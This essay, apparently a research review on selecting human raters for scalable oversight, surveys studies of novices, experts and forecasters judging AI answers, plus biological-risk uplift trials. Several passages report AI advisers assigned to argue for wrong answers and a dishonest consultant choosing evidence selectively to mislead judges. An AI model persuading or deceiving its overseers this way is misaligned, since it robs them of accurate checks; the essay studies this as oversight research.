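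One reason may be that everyone saw the same AI answers. The ten people who researched the questions without AI also averaged 73%, but their scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, nearly twice what chance would produce. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while another two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to be sure, and the researchers recruited them separately. But if the pattern is real, seeing the AI's answer helps weak raters and holds back strong ones. A developer who tests raters only with the AI's answer in view might then never identify the strong ones.

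In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser that had been told which answer to defend. Those who rated their expertise higher were more often right at first, but they were not significantly better at resisting persuasion (p = 0.40). Only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced", so the study mostly compared people who knew a little with people who knew nothing.

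People who were confident in the right answer were somewhat harder to mislead. When the AI argued for a wrong answer, it persuaded an estimated 82% of people who had been 50% confident in the right one, and 60% of those who had been 90% confident. But confidence was a poor guide to knowledge on these questions, many of which were counterintuitive. Of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong.

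People also failed to learn from experience that the AI was unreliable unless they were told the right answers. In one experiment, each person had four conversations with the AI, which argued for the right answer every time with some people and for the wrong answer every time with others. It then tried to talk everyone out of a correct answer they had been sure of. Among people who had been told the right answer after each conversation, it succeeded 67% of the time if it had been reliable and 21% if it hadn't. Among people who received no feedback, it succeeded 38% and 48% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters in scalable oversight will often receive no feedback either.

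### Showing the evidence without the verdict

An AI could find the knowledge that raters lack, but how it presents that knowledge matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind with raters from Prolific, who judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for the average rater and 80.6% for a majority vote of raters.

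However, the majority vote was right on 71% of the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, while the fact-checker was right on 60%. Using human verdicts for those sentences and the fact-checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

They then gave raters different parts of the fact-checker's work on these 280 sentences. Raters who saw its searches, quoted evidence, reasoning and verdict together were right 86% of the time when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing raters two such reports that argued for opposite verdicts made little difference in either case.

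The best results came from showing raters only the searches and the quoted evidence. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 79% when the fact-checker's verdict was right, and stayed about the same when it was wrong (64%, compared with 62% unaided). The combined system reached 91.3% with a majority vote among raters who had this evidence.

These raters weren't specialists in the subjects of the sentences, so a good quotation could replace some of the knowledge they lacked. Quotations work for this task because a single passage can often show whether a sentence is accurate. They are less useful when a rater has to know whether an unusual surgical technique is acceptable.

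In a later round, after the same pool of raters had gained practice, the quoted evidence no longer made a detectable difference to their accuracy. Showing them the fact-checker's full report with its verdict and confidence now made them less accurate. Their unaided accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, though perhaps partly because weaker raters had stopped taking part. Help designed for beginners may therefore be wrong for experienced raters, and a test of experts should include versions with and without that help.

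### Experts who see an AI's mistake

The planted errors in *EduPanel* show how experts respond to an AI's mistakes after forming their own opinion. Twelve people scored teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing, then saw an AI's scores and reasons and said how far they agreed. The researchers had secretly changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, which produced 26 usable errors.

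The experts caught 29% of the planted two-point errors and 55% of the four-point ones. For a randomly chosen planted error and a randomly chosen correct AI score, there was a 77% chance that an expert agreed less with the error. The experts changed their own scores only 21% of the time when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% of the time when it was correct, so they don't seem to have simply copied the AI's scores.

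But these raters were experts in teaching, not necessarily in the subjects of the videos. They had at least an undergraduate degree and some teaching experience, and the study did not compare them with novices. The researchers also removed planted errors that raters could recognise only with knowledge from outside the video, which are the most likely to reveal an advantage for subject specialists.

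One real mistake shows how background knowledge might help. A biology video said that cells copy their DNA during prophase I, an early stage of the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. They actually copy it before division begins. The AI noticed the error, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge it. A biology teacher would have had a much better chance of spotting the error.

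### Do experts trust AI too little?

Novices tend to accept too much of an AI's advice and experts too little, according to the research summarised in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026). For example, experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with novices from Prolific on decisions about tutoring. The novices were more accurate overall because they followed the AI more often, and it was right about 80% of the time. The tutors sometimes rejected correct advice. A developer who ranked these raters by overall accuracy would choose the novices, even though they accepted more of the AI's mistakes than the tutors did.

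In an experiment on investment advice, *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) also found that people with less expertise moved further towards the AI's recommendation on every measure of behaviour. That alone doesn't show that people with more expertise judged better, since someone who ignores all advice would also move less.

To know whether scepticism is useful, we need to separate cases when the AI is right from cases when it is wrong. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) did this with 46 dermatology physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions and could change their answers after seeing the AI's answers and the sources it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table, calculated from the published counts, shows where the change came from.

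| Physician's first answer | AI's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

The AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physicians had already chosen the right answer in 48 of those, so their knowledge gave them a chance to catch about half of its errors. They then gave up the right answer in 17 cases because of the AI and kept it in 31, about a third of the AI's errors. When the physicians hadn't known the answer, they never reached it by finding a flaw in the AI's reasoning.

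The physicians were also too sceptical at times. They kept a wrong answer in 61 of the 171 cases in which the AI could have corrected them, and in another six cases they abandoned a right answer that the AI shared. With AI help, they were less accurate than the AI alone, which was right 87.5% of the time. Only the AI was right in 67 cases, and only the physician's final answer was right in 31. An expert's objection is therefore a good reason to check an answer again, but using it directly as a training label would often penalise correct answers.

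This experiment had no lay group either. Laypeople would presumably have known far fewer answers and so had fewer chances to catch an error, but we can't tell whether they would have given up their correct answers more easily.

Other medical studies differ on how often AI misleads specialists. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians advice from a systematically biased AI. The clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice didn't solve the problem. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which accuracy fell in only 0.6% of observations after pathologists saw the AI's output, and 0.2% of observations met the paper's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error.

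Those percentages include all the cases in which the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. By the same measure, only 3% of the physicians' decisions in Chanda and colleagues' experiment changed from right to wrong. But when the physicians were right and the AI was wrong, they deferred to the AI 35% of the time.

Physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the cited sources supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and some physicians may have judged a source supportive because the AI had already convinced them. Researchers could test this by showing some physicians the sources before the AI's answer and others the answer first. Jain and colleagues' results give reason to expect that people read evidence more critically when no verdict comes with it.

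## Do general reasoning traits predict good judgment?

The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment knew their subject, but they sometimes abandoned correct answers because of the AI. A developer might do better to choose raters for how they think, which psychologists can measure in minutes. The best evidence on whether such measurements predict good judgment comes from forecasting, where researchers can eventually check predictions against events rather than expert opinion.

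### Five traits and their tests

| Trait | Sample item | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Which number comes next: 2, 3, 5, 8, 12? (17) | Number of right answers |
| Cognitive reflection | A patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48. When did it cover half the lake? (Day 47, though 24 is tempting) | Number of right answers |
| Numeracy | If you throw a five-sided die 50 times, how many throws will show an odd number on average? (30) | Number of right answers |
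| Need for cognition (enjoyment of effortful thinking) | "I would prefer complex to simple problems." | Average agreement, often from 1 to 5 |
| Actively open-minded thinking (willingness to reason against one's own beliefs) | "People should take into consideration evidence that goes against their beliefs." | Average agreement, often from 1 to 5 or 1 to 6 |

Many tests of fluid intelligence use matrices. The test-taker sees a grid of shapes with one missing, works out the pattern and picks the shape that completes it.

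The first three tests in the table measure ability, and they overlap because the lily pad question takes some arithmetic as well as reflection. Psychologists have therefore written verbal versions of the cognitive reflection test. One item asks what place you are in after you overtake the runner in second place. The correct answer is second, not first. The other two are questionnaires in which people describe themselves. Someone can sincerely agree that she should consider opposing evidence and then not do it, and a job applicant can easily guess which answers look good.

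The questionnaires can also be unreliable. Psychologists use a statistic called Cronbach's alpha, normally between 0 and 1, to check whether the items in a test measure the same thing. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, gave several of these tests to volunteers in a forecasting tournament. Alpha was 0.80 for cognitive reflection and 0.85 for need for cognition, but only 0.64 for an eight-item scale of open-mindedness. When they gave that scale to Mechanical Turk workers a year later, alpha fell to 0.24. A scale that noisy would hide much of any real link with accuracy, so if open-mindedness seems to predict little, the reason may be the questionnaire.

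### What made forecasters accurate

Between 1987 and 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political forecasts from experts. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that many of them did worse than chance, and that simple rules such as extending the current trend beat all of them. But a questionnaire about how the experts thought helped to predict which ones did better. Tetlock called the weaker forecasters hedgehogs, because they "know one big thing", apply it everywhere and are confident in their predictions. He called the stronger ones foxes, who combine many small ideas and doubt their ability to predict. Since both groups were experts, the result suggests that how people think matters even among those who know the field.

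Tetlock then moved from studying experts to studying amateurs. In 2011, a research agency of the US intelligence services began a four-year forecasting tournament. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. They recruited thousands of online volunteers, who estimated the probabilities of events such as a fatal clash in the South China Sea. Each year, the project named its most accurate 2% "superforecasters" and grouped them into teams.

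Forecasting skill is real and fairly stable. About 70% of superforecasters, the top 2% of forecasters, kept their status the following year, compared with the 2% or so expected if accuracy were all luck. Some of that persistence may have come from working in teams, because people in teams were 23% more accurate on average than people working alone. But across all forecasters, accuracy in one year had a correlation of 0.65 with accuracy in the next.

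Mellers and colleagues (2015) investigated which traits went with forecasting accuracy. In Kokotajlo's summary of their results, the best forecasters scored higher on intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness than the other volunteers, who were already well above average. No single trait dominated. According to the blog Slate Star Codex, being well informed correlated with accuracy about as strongly as IQ did, so even among generalists, knowledge seems to have mattered as much as reasoning ability.

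A model combining all the measurements had a correlation of 0.64 with forecasters' accuracy, so it explained about 41% of the variation in their accuracy. That figure overstates how well personality and ability tests predict accuracy, because the model also included whether people had been trained in probability, whether they worked in a team, how long they deliberated and how often they updated their forecasts. A developer can't measure most of those before hiring someone.

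Himmelstein and colleagues measured traits before the forecasting began, which is closer to the developer's situation. In the first season of a later tournament, 326 volunteers answered as many of 188 geopolitical questions as they liked. Intelligence, thinking style, political knowledge, overconfidence, education, age and gender together explained only 14% of the differences in accuracy. In the second season, with 547 paid Mechanical Turk workers and a shorter set of tests, the figure was 11%.

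Past accuracy added much more predictive power. Once 80 questions in the first season had known outcomes, a model that included each forecaster's past accuracy as well as the traits explained between 34% and 57% of the differences in accuracy on later questions. The higher figure came from a method that adjusted for each question's difficulty and how early people answered it. Past accuracy became more useful than traits after as few as 20 questions.

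At that early stage, however, the best predictor in a volunteer's record was the number of forecasts she had made, including revisions. Her past accuracy became the best predictor only after about 40 questions. Among the paid workers, who had to make at least five forecasts a week, past accuracy was the best predictor from the start. This suggests that the volunteers' accuracy depended partly on how much work they chose to do, which a reasoning test would not measure.

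Tetlock says that commitment to updating one's beliefs and improving oneself predicts who becomes a superforecaster about three times as well as intelligence does. Kokotajlo looked for the data behind this claim but couldn't find any, nor could he find an explanation of how Tetlock had measured this commitment.

Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, reviewed more than 40 ways of identifying good forecasters. They rank measures of past accuracy first, followed by agreement with other forecasters and behaviour such as frequent updating. Traits come fourth, ahead only of expertise, which includes credentials, experience and knowledge tests.

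### A short test for forecasters

A forecasting record takes months to build, so the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that Tetlock helped to found, has tried to develop a quicker test. In one study from this project, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (*Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, 2024) gave 170 people recruited on Facebook a set of cognitive tests that produced 20 scores, and also had them forecast 15 quantities. Each person's average test score correlated at 0.70 with their forecasting accuracy. In a second study, with 1,194 people and 36 questions, the correlation was about 0.67.

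Three kinds of test were the most informative:

- **Matrices**, the puzzles with a missing shape.
- **Denominator neglect**, which tests whether people are misled by large numbers. For example, a person might have to choose between a 9-in-100 and a 1-in-10 chance of winning. The second is better, but nine winning tickets can look like more than one.
- **Bayesian updating**, which tests how far people change their minds in response to evidence. In a typical problem, one bag contains 70% red chips and another contains 30%. Someone picks a bag at random, draws a chip, puts it back and draws again. If both chips are red, the probability that they came from the mostly red bag is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%.

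The full set of tests took about 103 minutes. Scores on a 17-minute selection that included cognitive reflection, numeracy and denominator neglect still correlated with accuracy at 0.61. The denominator neglect test alone, which takes two or three minutes, correlated with accuracy at above 0.5.

These correlations are much stronger than those from the tournaments. A correlation of 0.67 means that a trait explains 45% of the differences between people, while traits in the tournaments explained at most 14%. One likely reason is restriction of range, since people who volunteer for a forecasting tournament are already unusually able, while a Facebook sample probably varies more. Another is that Merkle and colleagues' forecasting questions all asked people to predict the future value of a series of numbers, which requires much the same skill as several of the cognitive tests, such as continuing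 a number series or reading a graph. Deciding whether an AI has misread a legal contract resembles those tests less, so the correlation for raters would probably be lower.

Even a correlation of 0.67 leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one person. If both scores follow a bell curve, someone at the 90th percentile on the tests will on average be at about the 80th percentile in forecasting. About two-thirds of such people will fall between the 55th and 95th percentiles.

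Merkle and colleagues also found that the tests gave more information about weak forecasters than about strong ones. A developer could use them to screen out people who are likely to judge badly, but the tests are less suited to finding the "superjudges" that Irving and Askell hoped for. If debate works once judges pass some threshold of ability, screening out weak judges may be enough.

The institute's finished version, *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, takes an hour and accounts for 75% of the differences in people's accuracy. Sensitivity to base rates (how often something usually happens) and Bayesian reasoning predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence. But the test also contains real forecasting questions, so the 75% partly reflects how well people's accuracy on some forecasts predicts their accuracy on others. In an earlier version, the cognitive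 tasks alone accounted for about 40% of the differences and the whole test for more than 60%, according to a Good Judgment Project participant's post on Telling the Future, *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*.

Two-thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile on the finished test, so a developer who hired only the top quarter would have rejected a third of them. But the top 20% of test-takers forecast about as accurately as superforecasters, so people with that level of skill may not be rare.

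### Forecasters against experts

None of this shows that good reasoners beat people who know the subject, which would require both groups to answer the same questions. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts forecast threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have known outcomes.

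Superforecasters, chosen for their forecasting records, were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field, despite lacking the experts' training. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who averaged 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant, roughly the 3rd percentile.

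The questions may have made it hard for either group to outperform the other, because knowledge and reasoning could add little to a simple rule. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend.

The two groups did differ on AI, where things changed quickly. The table shows the probability each group gave to the result that occurred.

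| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about stories) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and AI experts both underestimated AI progress, but the experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from the superforecasters. Relying on how things usually go works well until something unusual happens, and the experts may have known enough about AI to anticipate it.

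The experts' lead on the AI questions could come from a general optimism about technology as well as from knowledge. They were more optimistic than the superforecasters on all six questions, four about AI and two about climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Four AI questions, three of them about test scores, are too few to tell how much of the experts' lead came from optimism and how much from knowledge.

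The tournament also gives reason to be cautious about using people's accuracy on resolved questions to choose judges for unresolved ones. Participants who were more accurate on the 38 resolved questions did not hold systematically different views about the risks facing humanity by 2100. If two people with equally good records disagree about something nobody can check yet, we can't use their records to decide whom to believe.

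*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities and Misha_Yagudin, 2022), written for the research consultancy Arb, found surprisingly few studies that compared the two groups, though many people interested in forecasting had believed that superforecasters were clearly better than experts. In the best study, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Only one study, which was unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters' advantage was about 3%.

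They mainly disputed the claim that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts by 30%. The study behind it, by Goldstein and colleagues, had no group made up only of superforecasters. It compared the analysts' internal prediction market with the Good Judgment Project's best formula for combining forecasts. That formula used forecasts from thousands of ordinary forecasters and a few dozen superforecasters, gave more weight to those with good records, and pushed the result towards 0% or 100%. When the forecasters also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts, and the plain average of their forecasts was notably worse, so much of the 30% came from the formula rather than the forecasters.

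The analysts may not have been experts on the questions either. A commenter on the Arb review pointed out that a specialist on the Horn of Africa could have been forecasting the price of the rouble. Warren Hatch replied for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, and objected that most of the studies in the review hadn't included superforecasters. He argued that the best results come from combining superforecasters with experts. Both points make it harder to support the old claim that superforecasters outperform experts, but they don't show that experts are better.

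The Arb review also suggested, with 40% confidence, that expertise might matter more in complex technical fields such as machine learning. The tournament's AI results are consistent with that. In slower-moving fields, the evidence suggests that experts and people with a strong forecasting record perform about equally well.

### Traits and judging an AI's work

Unlike forecasters, who start with a question, raters start with an AI's answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) measured traits in people doing something closer to a rater's job. The 214 participants reviewed an AI's work on five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews. For each task, they saw the AI's plan and the draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Some participants also had to answer questions about the plan, for example by identifying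 an assumption behind one of its steps. Everyone then wrote feedback, which counted as accurate if it identified the planted error or correctly found none.

Ghosh and colleagues report that people with higher scores for actively open-minded thinking were less accurate. The odds ratio was 0.72, so if one person had a 50% chance of being right, someone one unit higher on the scale would have a 42% chance. Need for cognition seemed to help slightly, with an odds ratio of 1.21, but the effect could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

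It would be surprising if open-mindedness made people worse at finding errors, and the direction of this result may be reversed. In the raw data, people who had to identify an assumption were the most accurate of the four groups, and those who had to imagine a step of the plan going wrong were the least accurate. The statistical model that produced the odds ratios exactly reverses the order of all four groups. Likewise, people were less accurate on tasks with a planted error in the raw data but more accurate on them in the model. Adjusting for traits shouldn't reverse these results, especially since the researchers assigned people to groups without regard to their traits.

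The simplest explanation is that the model predicted mistakes instead of accurate answers. Ghosh and colleagues interpret another odds ratio below 1, in an extended version of the model, as fewer mistakes. If the original model also predicted mistakes, open-mindedness helped, with an odds ratio for accuracy of 1 / 0.72, or about 1.39, and need for cognition may have hurt slightly. Until someone checks the original data, a developer shouldn't rely on either result.

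A separate finding from the experiment doesn't have this problem. Participants rated how ready the AI's work was before and after the questions about its plan. Those who scored as more open-minded on the questionnaire were less likely to change their rating (odds ratio 0.60). Perhaps they had already considered the objections, or perhaps people who call themselves open-minded aren't especially willing to change their minds. Either way, a high score doesn't reliably indicate that a rater will reconsider.

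Cognitive reflection has better support, though from a different task. Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, asked 73 Mechanical Turk workers to read short Wikipedia passages and write difficult multiple-choice questions about them. They recorded signs that a worker was taking shortcuts, such as spending little time, copying phrases from the passage, or always entering the right answer as the first option. They then invited the 59 workers who wrote at least five questions to take numerical and verbal tests of cognitive reflection, and 49 did.

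Workers who took more shortcuts tended to score lower on the tests, and the correlation was strongest for a measure that combined several kinds of shortcut. More of their questions were also invalid, and AI models could more easily answer their questions without properly understanding the passage.

Writing a question isn't the same as judging an answer, but both are easy to do carelessly. Inattention caused many of the wrong verdicts in the debate experiments, so a test that identifies workers who take shortcuts could help in choosing raters. But the test may not measure a lasting trait. Someone who is rushing through paid tasks that week will also rush through the test, and might do well at both with more time or better pay.

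### Would a good forecaster make a good judge?

Psychologists distinguish two standards of good judgment, which *How generalizable is good judgment?* calls correspondence (whether judgments match the facts) and coherence (whether they are logically consistent with each other). Forecasting tournaments reward correspondence, but people who do well in them seem to be good at coherence too. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that accurate forecasters also tend to excel at other quantitative and logical problems. Kokotajlo mentions experiments in which superforecasters were less prone to common biases than ordinary people. This supports Irving and Askell's hope that the ability to evaluate arguments carries over from one subject to another.

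But forecasters work under better conditions than most judges. They find out what happened, so they can learn from their mistakes. They can usually choose which questions to answer, look for information wherever they like, and revise a forecast weeks later. A debate judge is assigned a question and sees only what the debaters show her. If a forecaster succeeds partly because she follows the news more diligently than others, that advantage won't help her judge a finished transcript. It could help in open consultancy if she has time to do her own research.

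The biggest difference from forecasting is that an AI may be trying to persuade the judge. A dishonest consultant picks evidence for its effect on the judge, whereas the news a forecaster reads wasn't written to change her forecast. Suppose a judge thinks a consultant's answer is 50% likely to be right, and the consultant shows her three quotations that support it. If the quotations are independent and each is twice as likely to turn up when the answer is right as when it is wrong, her odds should rise to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, or 89%. But if the text is long enough for the consultant to find three such quotations whichever answer it has to defend, she should stay at 50%.

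The tests of Bayesian updating don't measure whether people notice that evidence has been chosen selectively, because the chips in those tests come out of the bag at random. A judge could do every calculation correctly and still be easy to fool. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, sceptics were harder for a lone AI consultant to mislead, so a forecaster's readiness to update could be a weakness in that setting. In a debate, the opponent can quote what the first debater left out, which makes the evidence more like the mixed evidence that forecasters are used to.

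Base rates may also be less useful to judges than to forecasters. In the Good Judgment Project's training, comparing the event with similar past events was the only principle clearly associated with accurate forecasts. In open consultancy, a rater can apply this principle by asking how often the AI is right about similar questions, but that won't tell her which answers are wrong. In a debate where sides are assigned at random, each debater has a 50% chance of defending the right answer, so the base rate doesn't help.

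Forecasting skill should therefore carry over better to debate than to consultancy. Researchers could test this by giving debate and consultancy judges the 17-minute set of tests that Merkle and colleagues selected, plus a few problems in which someone with a stake in the outcome has chosen the evidence. If those problems predicted who resists a dishonest consultant and the 17-minute set didn't, developers would need to select judges for a skill that forecasting tournaments hardly measure.

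## What does biological-risk testing show about experts as judges?

Before releasing a model, some AI developers test whether it could help somebody make a biological weapon. Nobody can test that directly, so developers have people attempt safer tasks with the model's help, and ask others to judge how dangerous its advice would be. Superforecasters and domain experts both predicted the outcome of one such test, so we can compare their accuracy.

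People do four different jobs in these tests, and developers may call any of them experts.

| Job | What the person does | What she mainly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Attempts a task, with or without AI, while researchers measure how well she does | Whatever background the researchers want to study, which may be none |
| Red-teamer | Plays the part of an attacker and tries to get dangerous help from the model | Enough knowledge to ask useful questions, and skill with AI models |
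| Grader | Scores plans or answers produced by other people or by a model | Knowledge of which mistakes would make a plan fail |
| Forecaster | Predicts the result of a test, or estimates what it means for real-world risk | Good calibration and a sense of base rates, plus some knowledge of the field |

A virologist may immediately spot the fatal mistake in a plan but have little idea how many beginners would make it, because finding mistakes and predicting how often people make them are different skills.

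### The Active Site trial

An uplift study measures how much access to AI improves people's performance on a task. The largest one in a physical biology laboratory took place in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks, 153 novices worked without human guidance on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They tried to produce a harmless virus that researchers use in gene therapy.

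Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the models' safeguards switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The difference isn't significant (p = 0.76), but so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI got further through the steps of each task, and the researchers later used a statistical model to estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times. The AI models tested were much weaker than today's, so the result is a poor guide to what current ones could do.

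The trial is useful for studying judges because staff measured participants' samples with laboratory instruments, so nobody had to decide whether the work looked convincing. The researchers set numerical thresholds for success, and the staff didn't know which group each sample came from. Choosing the thresholds still took some expert judgment, and the researchers lowered one of them after the trial ended but before they learned who had been in which group.

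Hong and colleagues also looked for traits that predicted success at growing human cells, the only core task that many people completed. In the internet group, people with higher nonverbal reasoning scores were more likely to succeed (odds ratio 1.95). The AI group's odds ratio was similar (1.84) but could have been due to chance. Earlier experience of biology didn't predict success, but the researchers had excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory work, so there was little experience to compare. These results also concern how well participants did the task themselves, and a person who can reason through an unfamiliar procedure isn't necessarily good at judging someone else's work.

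### Who predicted the result best?

Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group would complete the core tasks. The table shows the median forecasts, as reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| Forecasters | Internet only | AI and internet |
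|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median biosecurity expert's forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Allowing for chance, the true success rate for people like those in the AI group could plausibly be between about 2% and 13%. The superforecasters' median forecast is a little above that range, and the virologists' is far above it.

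The gaps between groups are uncertain because there were so few forecasters. When Parry and colleagues compared virologists with everyone else, the difference was not statistically significant for either the AI group (p = 0.065) or the internet group (p = 0.18). The evidence for a difference between superforecasters and both kinds of expert combined was even weaker (p = 0.24 and p = 0.73). These were t-tests, which compare averages, and a few extreme forecasts can distort the average of a small group.

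Parry and colleagues also used a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing random samples from the participants to see how often the pattern would reappear. In more than 75% of these samples, superforecasters had the lowest medians, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. Parry and colleagues call the ordering robust, which seems generous because researchers usually want a pattern to hold in about 95% of samples.

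Another of their results makes luck a less likely explanation. They scored everyone on 12 questions with known outcomes, and the 15 most accurate people included ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and none of the 17 virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group, the chance of no virologist making the top 15 would be under 2%. But the questions all came from the same survey, so anyone who overestimated the novices probably did badly on several of them.

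The superforecasters may also have been right partly out of habit, since those in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had likewise expected less from new technology than the experts did. This trial is a single case, and people who usually predict low numbers will do well whenever the true number is low.

The virologists' main mistake was badly misjudging how well novices would do without AI, rather than how much AI would help. Their median forecasts imply that AI would add ten percentage points to the novices' success rate, compared with eight for the superforecasters. In relative terms, the virologists expected AI to make success 1.3 times as likely, while the superforecasters expected it to make success twice as likely. Misjudging how novices do without AI would matter just as much today, however much the models have improved since.

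### Why would experts overrate novices?

A virologist has done these procedures so often that she may no longer notice how many small decisions they involve. The beginners she knows are mostly students who chose the subject, follow a written protocol and can ask a supervisor when something goes wrong. Active Site instead gave its participants an objective and an inventory that included irrelevant materials, and left them to work out the rest. Virologists' intuitions about such participants don't meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliability, because virologists get plenty of feedback on supervised students and almost none on people working alone.

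Dropouts explain little of the gap. The researchers counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures. But even if all nine successes came from the 128 who kept attending, their success rate was only 7%.

The trial's designers also overestimated how often novices would succeed. After consulting experts and running pilot tests, they planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. However, they underestimated novices at growing cells. They expected novices to struggle because the task depends on sterile technique and on recognising healthy cells by eye, which people usually learn from a mentor, but 55% of those without AI succeeded. Specialists may therefore misjudge which steps are hard for beginners as well as how hard the whole job is.

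Developers face the same problem when they decide which verdicts to leave to generalists. A chemist may not know which of a model's chemistry errors a layperson could catch, so a small test with laypeople would be more reliable than asking the chemist.

Superforecasters may have had an advantage because they asked how such experiments usually turn out. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects that social science experiments will find. Someone who knows this, and knows that complicated projects often fail, can make a reasonable forecast without knowing much virology. But expecting most beginners to fail doesn't help identify the step where a particular beginner went wrong.

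It's much harder to tell who is right about the danger itself. Parry and colleagues asked for the probability that, in 2028, people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. The most accurate forecasters of the trial gave a median of 0.18%, so they were only slightly less worried about an outbreak.

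Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's results. Thirty left their estimate unchanged, 26 lowered it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. Their estimates also moved closer together, but the forecasters had seen each other's answers by then, so this may be imitation as much as learning. There is still no outcome to score the estimates against.

### Novices who outscore experts

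On written tests, novices with AI can do very well. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, asks about practical problems in virology, often with images. For each question, the test-taker has to pick out all the true statements from a list. Experts average only 22%, but the marking is strict. Someone who judged each of six statements correctly 78% of the time would get all six right on only 23% of questions.

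In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices the VCT and seven other sets of written or computer-based tasks. Ten people without a scientific background answered questions over two months, sometimes with several leading models to consult and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47 people, who had studied science or engineering and could program, mostly did one long task each.

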